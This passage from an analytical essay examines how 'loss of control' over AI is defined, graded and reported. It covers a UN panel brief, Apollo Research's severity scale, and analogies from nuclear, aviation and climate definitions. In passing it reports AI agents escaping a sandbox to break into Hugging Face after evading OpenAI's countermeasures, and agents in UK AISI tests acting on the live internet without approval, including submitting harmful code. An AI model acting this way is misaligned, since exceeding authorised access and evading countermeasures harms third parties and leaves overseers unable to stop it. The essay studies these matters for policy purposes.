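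Reports that the panel "called" for action have some basis. The press release quotes panel member Qinghua Lu as saying that existing safeguards need adapting and that new ones are necessary. A reporter could reasonably treat a member's statement as the panel's, but the distinction matters to the panel because its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it.

The UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Key risk factors for AI loss of control came together* (2026) reuses the headline and opening of the press release. This avoids errors that paraphrasing could introduce, but it also repeats a headline that omits the word "severe".

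Three articles and a reprint are too few to show how the press in general treated the brief. But they dropped the qualification even though the press release stated it clearly, and a news service inside the UN dropped it too. In the BMJ study of health research, exaggeration in the news often began in the press release. Here the press release included the qualification, but only in the fourth paragraph, after the headline, the subheading and Bengio's statement had used the term without it.

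### Salvaggio's objection to the definition of AI

The panel's use of the term "AI" is contested, as is its use of "loss of control." In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the Preliminary Report's definition of AI leaves out the people who build the systems.

He traces the wording through earlier documents. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some degree of autonomy. In 2023 it dropped both phrases and referred to "explicit or implicit objectives". The EU restored "designed to operate" in its 2024 AI Act. The UN panel removed that phrase again, along with any mention of objectives, and described AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act".

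Each edit looks minor, but together they resemble hedge drift. Salvaggio thinks the outcome is political, because governments will use the panel's work as a reference and may copy its blind spot. He also blames Bengio's concern with existential risk. In his view, it treats AI as a powerful being, which is free advertising for the companies that make it.

This criticism is accurate about the text but weaker about Bengio. The OECD removed "human-defined" in 2023, before the panel existed, and if Glenn's slides are right, most of the panel's members were resisting Bengio's priorities. Outside the definition, the report also mentions developers frequently. The UN panel writes, for example, that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

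Salvaggio quotes one such passage with approval, "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions", and says that the rest of the report undermines it. In context, the passage is about systems that persuade and manipulate people, a qualification his argument omits.

He also complains that the panel illustrates AI's harms mostly with large language models and its benefits with other kinds of system. This resembles the complaint about "loss of control" because in both cases a single term covers different things, and evidence about one may affect how readers see another. The panel does tell readers that the difference between general-purpose and task-specific AI matters, but it does less to distinguish the meanings of "loss of control".

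Defenders of the panel could reply that a definition can leave out who makes a thing without excusing them when it fails. That seems right for "AI", but less so for "loss of control", because control always belongs to somebody. The panel's brief refers only to what "humans" cannot do, but whether "humans" lost control in July depends on which humans one means. OpenAI had the means to stop the agents but didn't know it needed to, while Hugging Face knew it was under attack but didn't know whose agents were responsible.

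Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, apply a similar criticism to the breach. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating it, and Nguyen and colleagues complain that much of the public discussion of these inquiries repeats the companies' talk of rogue, autonomous or misaligned agents. They fear that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour and neglect the test environment and the managers' decisions could end up building OpenAI's defence for it.

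This criticism partly applies to the UN panel, since its definition includes the word "autonomous" and the title of its brief includes "misalignment". But the panel also says the immediate lesson of the breach concerns overlooked security practices, which were people's responsibility.

The panel's members affirm only broad agreement with the Preliminary Report, and none has to endorse every point. Agreement among 40 experts on a definition shows that they could all accept it, but several may prefer another, and outsiders like Salvaggio may reject it.

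## Definitions and scales that would block a switch

Reporters could easily drop the UN panel's caveat about severe cases because the caveat was separate from the term "loss of control". A graded definition divides loss of control into named levels with stated boundaries, so the severity is part of the name. Researchers have proposed such definitions for AI. Nuclear regulators have used a graded scale since 1990. Aviation and climate science show what happens when organisations define one phrase in two ways.

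### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues sorted the 12 concrete scenarios from their literature review by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, and interrupting it can involve more than stopping the AI system. An engineered virus, for example, would keep spreading after somebody switched off the AI that released it.

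Neither quality has a natural unit, so the researchers used economic cost as a stand-in for both. They found published cost estimates for half of the scenarios and made rough calculations for the rest. They then placed the costs on a logarithmic scale, where $1 is 0 and $550 trillion is 100:

position = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The least costly scenario, at $30 billion, scores about 71. Stix and colleagues divided this scale into three degrees.

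| Degree | What it covers | Where it lies | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion (position 62) | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | Between $1.4 billion and existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

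The lower boundary comes from a 2011 assessment in which American government agencies decided how costly an event must be to matter nationally. Stix and colleagues took the threshold for cyberattacks on data, $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. The agencies set the threshold for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure at $100 million. The 12 scenarios don't help in choosing between these thresholds, because even the least costly scenario is about 21 times the higher threshold. A boundary at $100 million or at $20 billion would have sorted them all the same way.

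Stix and colleagues don't count Deviation as loss of control, although it is one of the three degrees. One of their examples is Operator, an OpenAI agent that bought something without asking after its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. They say some such cases may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse ones, but they infer that the term doesn't cover them because none of the concrete scenarios was this mild. That inference is weak, since most of the works they reviewed never use the term.

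Stix and colleagues have a better argument about the EU's Code of Practice. Its wording could cover an agent that deletes a database, but the Code lists loss of control as a systemic risk, and systemic risks must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. They conclude that the drafters probably didn't mean to include minor cases. This weakens the case for counting the Hugging Face breach under the Code, although the effects of a break-in at a platform used by many developers could spread much further than those of one deleted database.

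A more basic limitation of the scale is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario lies on a diagonal line and the graph shows only one measurement. They acknowledge that severity and persistence can differ but consider them close enough for these 12 scenarios. The two would differ widely for an AI system that copied itself across the internet, did almost no damage and could never be removed. Its low cost would make it a Deviation, but nobody could regain control of it, which is loss of control in the narrow sense.

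The scale also has no clear place for gradual disempowerment, one of the outcomes people disagree about most. Stix and colleagues illustrate Strict loss of control with extinction and leave gradual disempowerment out of their study. If people survived but could never again direct their own future, this might count as Strict, because some definitions of existential catastrophe include the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. But economic cost would be a poor way to detect it, since an economy that AI systems ran for their own purposes might produce more than ever.

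In bounded loss of control, the top of the scale is almost 400,000 times as costly as the lower boundary, so the same label could apply to a regional blackout and a world war. An advocate could win agreement about the blackout and then treat it as agreement about the war, without leaving the category. Stix and colleagues say that none of their boundaries is exact, and they expect further research to divide this category.

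*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* offers a rival scheme that includes disempowerment. It starts from the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition, under which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This wording is clearer than the previous edition's "no clear path". The paper treats these as separate levels, "extremely costly" and "impossible", and notes that an impossible case need not end in extinction, since people might live on in a dystopia or at the margins. It then divides the extremely costly cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI system works against human control, and accidental ones, which include gradual disempowerment.

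That last placement is debatable, because people who had forgotten how to run their institutions without AI might find disempowerment impossible to reverse, not just difficult. The scheme also has no level for a deleted database, because the paper is about catastrophes. Someone writing a general assessment would have to add one.

### A ladder based on whether people can intervene

The opinion piece on military AI in Eurasia Review arranges its four meanings of "loss of control" on a scale: an incorrect recommendation, an unauthorised action, a failed intervention, and a system that nobody can bring back under control. A system's place on the scale depends mainly on whether people can still do something about it, not on what the damage costs.

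In the piece's hypothetical example, an operator finds that an AI logistics system is using unreliable data and suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The main interface confirms the suspension, but another agent, to which the system had delegated some of the work, keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service. The harm might be trivial, but by the piece's proposed standard, control of the operation has still failed because the people responsible could not stop consequential, unauthorised actions in time.

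The piece puts recent incidents on the lower rungs. The UK AI Security Institute ran 122 tests, and in 10 of them agents did things on the live internet that nobody had approved. In one case, an agent submitted harmful code to an open software project, but the person maintaining the project turned it down. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. These were unauthorised actions followed by a successful intervention.

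The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify. OpenAI's attempt to block its agents' routes in early July was arguably a failed intervention, but Apollo's scale would probably put the breach in the lowest category, since the damage disclosed so far looks well below $1.4 billion. Neither answer is wrong, because Apollo's scale measures damage and the other measures whether people can intervene. An author who uses either scale should say which.

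Eurasia Review also distinguishes three states of evidence: evidence that a system exceeded its authority, evidence that people could not contain it in time, and no reliable evidence, in which case control is "unverified". The "unverified" category is useful because OpenAI didn't know that anything was wrong while the agents were attacking Hugging Face. A scale without that category would have made it look as though the agents were under control.

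The lowest level of the scale fits less well, because a bad recommendation isn't a loss of control, even in the broad sense, if the operator asked only for advice and can ignore it.

### How the nuclear scale treats near misses

After several nuclear accidents drew worldwide media attention in the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency had experts design a way to tell the public how serious an event was. They produced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990.

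IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) names seven levels, from mildest to most severe: anomaly, incident, serious incident, accident with local consequences, accident with wider consequences, serious accident and major accident. Level 0 is for events without safety significance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *INES Rating Information and User's Manual* calls Level 0 events "deviations", the same word Apollo Research chose for its lowest category.

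Each level of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Chernobyl is at Level 7, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is at Level 5, and an event in which radiation kills one person is at Level 4. The scale's designers particularly wanted to keep smaller events clearly separate from Chernobyl.

The most useful part of the IAEA's scale for AI is how it treats near misses. Officials consider how much harm could have followed and which safeguards still worked, and they can add a level for problems such as a poor safety culture. An event that had no actual consequences can't go above Level 3, however bad it might have been. The IAEA decided against rating events only by their consequences because every near miss would then be at the bottom and the scale would have little value.

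Under a similar rule for AI, an advocate could not rate the Hugging Face breach as a catastrophe just because the agents might have tampered with software that many developers use, and a skeptic could not rate it at zero just because they apparently didn't.

Under INES, officials also rate large accidents by the amount of radioactive material released rather than the doses people receive. Otherwise, a quick evacuation could lower an accident's rating by keeping doses low, even if the release was large. Similarly, Hugging Face's quick response limited the damage in July, but it doesn't make the agents' escape from their sandbox any less serious.

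When the facts are unclear, officials issue a provisional rating, then a final one, and explain any difference. According to the IAEA, almost 80 member states have appointed national officers for the scale. The manual warns against using the ratings to compare the safety of companies or countries, partly because serious events are too rare for meaningful statistics.

INES excludes security breaches and malicious acts, but many of the AI incidents of 2026 consist of agents breaking into computers. Nuclear officials can also measure a release of radiation, whereas nobody has a comparable unit for control. An AI scale should probably have three or four levels, because having seven, as INES does, would suggest a precision that nobody can achieve.

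### What aviation means by "loss of control"

In aviation, *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017), a joint document by an American-led safety team (CAST) and the UN's aviation agency (ICAO), defines loss of control in flight as "loss of aircraft control while, or deviation from intended flightpath, in flight".

The next sentence calls loss of control "an extreme manifestation" of such a deviation. This excludes an airliner that drifts slightly off course, which the earlier wording could cover if read literally. Under the usage notes, stalls count, including those that a pilot causes on purpose for practice. If a pilot in fog flies a working aircraft into a mountain, it doesn't count, because the aircraft was under control. If a mechanical failure makes an aircraft uncontrollable, investigators record a system failure and not a loss of control.

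These categories describe the type of event, and investigators judge its severity separately. They can also give an event several codes, so an engine failure followed by a loss of control gets a code for each. An AI incident could similarly have one label for what the system did and another for how hard it was to stop.

The document presents its definitions as targets that organisations can adopt, and not all of them have. IATA, the airlines' trade association, uses "loss of control in-flight" only for accidents in which the crew could not keep control and the deviation was "unrecoverable". A student pilot who practises a stall and recovers has lost control by the document's definition but not by IATA's. Aviation has much the same split between a broad and a narrow sense as AI does. As in the nuclear sector, specialists can probably tell from the context which sense applies.

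### Two definitions of climate change

In climate science, the split between broad and narrow definitions affected the public. The IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research, defines "climate change" as a lasting change in the state of the climate from natural or human causes. The UN's climate convention counts only change beyond natural variability that results from human activity altering the composition of the atmosphere. Lasting warming from a brighter sun would be climate change under the IPCC's definition but not under the convention's.

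*Misdefining "climate change"* (Pielke, 2005) quotes a 1997 warning about this from John Zillman, an active participant in the IPCC's work. When IPCC scientists said that the climate had changed over the past century, they meant only that it was different from before. A listener who knew the convention's definition would reasonably conclude that scientists had found humans responsible, so the meaning could switch between speaker and listener without anyone being dishonest.

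Pielke argues that the narrower definition also distorted policy, particularly by making adaptation look like a bad investment. If a poor country wanted flood defences, the convention's funding body could pay only for the share of the harm that climate change had added. The country had to calculate that share and find the rest of the money elsewhere. One IPCC report that used the convention's definition discussed both the costs and the benefits of cutting emissions, but only the costs of adapting. A sea wall would also protect people from ordinary storms, but the definition excluded that benefit.

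He also complains that the convention politicised science. It commits countries to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate, so people who disagreed about policy had a reason to fight over whether scientists could detect a human influence and call it dangerous.

The flood defences are good evidence that a definition can have consequences, because the wording determined who paid for what. Pielke's larger claim, that the definition is largely to blame for international gridlock, is less convincing, because under any definition cutting emissions would be expensive and countries would disagree about who should pay.

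The glossary of the IPCC's sixth assessment report quotes the convention's definition beside its own and explains the difference. The Safety Report and the UN panel could easily do the same for "loss of control". But few people read glossaries. Two decades after his original paper, Pielke (2025) still complained in *The Bad Science and Bad Policy* that hardly anyone knows that "climate change" means different things in science and in policy. If he is right, the distinction also has to appear in the findings.

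### Five drafting rules and an example

For a scientific assessment, it seems best to grade events by how hard it is to regain control, and to report the harm separately. Three levels would be enough for an illustration:

- Contained incident: an AI system exceeds its authority and people stop it by ordinary means, such as ending a test or revoking its credentials.
- Prolonged loss of control: ordinary means fail, and people regain control only at great cost, for instance by shutting down part of the internet.
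- Permanent loss of control: people have no feasible way to regain control, whether or not humanity survives.

Irreversible disempowerment belongs in the last level, even if nobody dies. The Hugging Face breach is a contained incident, because OpenAI stopped its agents by ordinary means once it understood what they were doing. Someone could dispute that classification because the agents had already got around one set of countermeasures, so the definitions would need worked examples like those in aviation. If nobody knows whether a system is still under control, the authors should say so instead of assigning a level.

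With levels like these, authors could follow five rules:

1. Never use "loss of control" on its own in a finding.
2. Name the level each time, and don't replace it with "it" or "this risk".
3. Attach each piece of evidence and each estimate of likelihood to one level.
4. State what the finding does not imply.
5. Carry the level into the summary and the headline.

Here is a paragraph from an imaginary assessment, under the headline "Loss of control is a growing risk":

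> Loss of control now happens in practice. Developers reported 14 cases last year. Experts regard loss of control as plausible, and it could be irreversible. But current systems lack the necessary capabilities, so the risk remains limited.

Each sentence is defensible under some meaning of "loss of control", but no single meaning makes them all true. The 14 cases are contained incidents, which fit the broad meaning, while the irreversible outcome and the missing capabilities belong to the narrow one. An advocate could quote the first three sentences for support, and a skeptic could quote the last.

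The rules produce a different headline, "Reports of contained AI incidents are rising, but experts disagree about permanent loss of control", and a different paragraph:

> Developers reported 14 contained incidents last year, up from five, and outside investigators confirmed 11 of them. The panel found no prolonged loss of control and thinks one is unlikely within two years, but its confidence is low because the evidence comes mainly from artificial tests. Members' estimates of the chance of a permanent loss of control by 2050 range from below 1% to above 20%. The contained incidents do not show that a permanent loss of control is likely or that people could stop more capable systems.

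The new version is more than twice as long, and some of the added length is clumsy repetition, but it blocks a switch between the broad and narrow meanings in either direction.

| Rule | Advocate's move that it stops | Skeptic's move that it stops |
|---|---|---|
| No bare term | Citing 14 cases of "loss of control" as if each had nearly become a takeover | Quoting the lack of "necessary capabilities" as if the 14 incidents had not happened |
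| Name the level each time | Going from 14 cases to "it could be irreversible", although "it" now means something else | Going from doubts about takeover to "the risk remains limited", although "the risk" now includes incidents |
| Tie evidence and likelihood to one level | Using confirmed incidents to make a permanent loss of control look well established | Using thin evidence about a permanent loss of control to make incidents look speculative |
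| State what does not follow | Presenting the incidents as proof that a permanent loss of control is coming | Presenting their containment as proof that people will always cope |
| Level in summary and headline | Sharing "a growing risk" as a warning of takeover | Mocking the headline as a prophecy of doom and ignoring the incidents beneath it |

The UN panel's September brief already follows one of these rules by stating that it does not predict severe loss of control, but its headline breaks another.

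An author can still argue that small failures lead to large ones, as long as they name both levels and give a reason.

### Whether the rules would survive in practice

Governments may prefer ambiguous text because it is easier to sign something each of them can read in its own way. That can be useful in a diplomatic declaration, which often aims to keep everyone talking. It is much less useful in a scientific assessment, because governments can't rely on a finding that has two readings. A scale with separate levels could even make agreement easier. Experts who disagree about a permanent loss of control may all accept that contained incidents have happened, and a report that uses levels can state each point separately. But if a government wants vague wording so that it won't have to act, clearer categories will only give it something else to object to.

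Laws are another difficulty, because the EU Code and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill have their own definitions and no scientific panel can overrule a legislature. An assessment can list the legal definitions that might cover each of its levels, much as the IPCC quotes the climate convention. It should also state that its levels don't decide what anyone must report. Otherwise a company might argue that it had nothing to tell the regulator because a "contained incident" is by definition not a loss of control. The INES manual has a similar disclaimer, which leaves reporting requirements to each country.

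The most serious objection is that whoever draws the boundaries gains influence. Under Apollo's scale, a company whose agents had caused a billion dollars of damage could truthfully say that it had never lost control of them, while a threshold based on the $100 million figure would make that statement false. The three levels proposed above have a similar weakness, because a company can describe almost anything it does in an emergency as an "ordinary" measure.

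Whoever assigns the ratings has influence too. In the nuclear system, the country where an event happens usually rates it, which gives officials a reason to prefer a low number. An AI developer would have the same temptation, and OpenAI's staff had sincerely concluded in June that there was no need to stop the test. The developer could instead issue a provisional rating and outsiders the final one, using boundaries and worked cases published before the incident. Whoever chose those cases would still have influence, but leaving the term undefined would pass that influence to whoever writes the headline.

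Journalists may drop the level whatever authors do, as some dropped the UN panel's caveat, so authors can choose names that do little harm when shortened. If a reporter shortens "severe loss of control" to "loss of control", readers can't tell which kind the panel meant, but "contained incident" is still accurate when shortened to "incident". This is a good reason to keep the words "loss of control" out of the lowest level's name, as Stix and colleagues do.

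If contained incidents are not called losses of control, a skeptic can cite the assessment as proof that nobody has ever lost control of an AI system. The sentence about what a finding does not imply would have to address this, but reporters may drop that sentence as well.

Numbers are harder to shorten than adjectives, and the Institute for Security and Technology already places incidents on a numbered scale. But numbers help only if everyone uses the same scale, as nuclear officials do with INES. In AI, one institute's "Level 2" could be someone else's "Class 0" or "Deviation", which would cause the same confusion with different labels.

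### Whether to give up the phrase

Authors could stop using "loss of control" if it has to be defined this carefully. They could write instead that an agent "exceeded its permissions", that engineers "could not stop the system for nine days", or that people "could never regain control of their institutions". Readers unfamiliar with the dispute would understand all three. INES, the international scale for nuclear events, has no level called "loss of control".

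The replacements have their own problems. "Takeover" suggests that an AI system seized power, so it fits badly if people gave the power away. "Rogue" has the same double meaning as "loss of control" and adds a hint of malice. People who think that small and large failures share a mechanism need a name for what those failures have in common, and they could reasonably complain if an assessment ruled out their view by removing the vocabulary for it. "Loss of control" will also stay in the EU Code and in California's SB 53 whatever scientists decide, so an assessment that never mentioned it would be hard for regulators to use.

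A compromise is to describe contained incidents in plain words, keep "loss of control" for the prolonged and permanent levels, and use the phrase without a qualifier only when quoting a law or another report. How much this would help depends on whether the phrase itself changes what readers believe. If it doesn't, the compromise would mostly benefit careful readers, who can already tell the senses apart.
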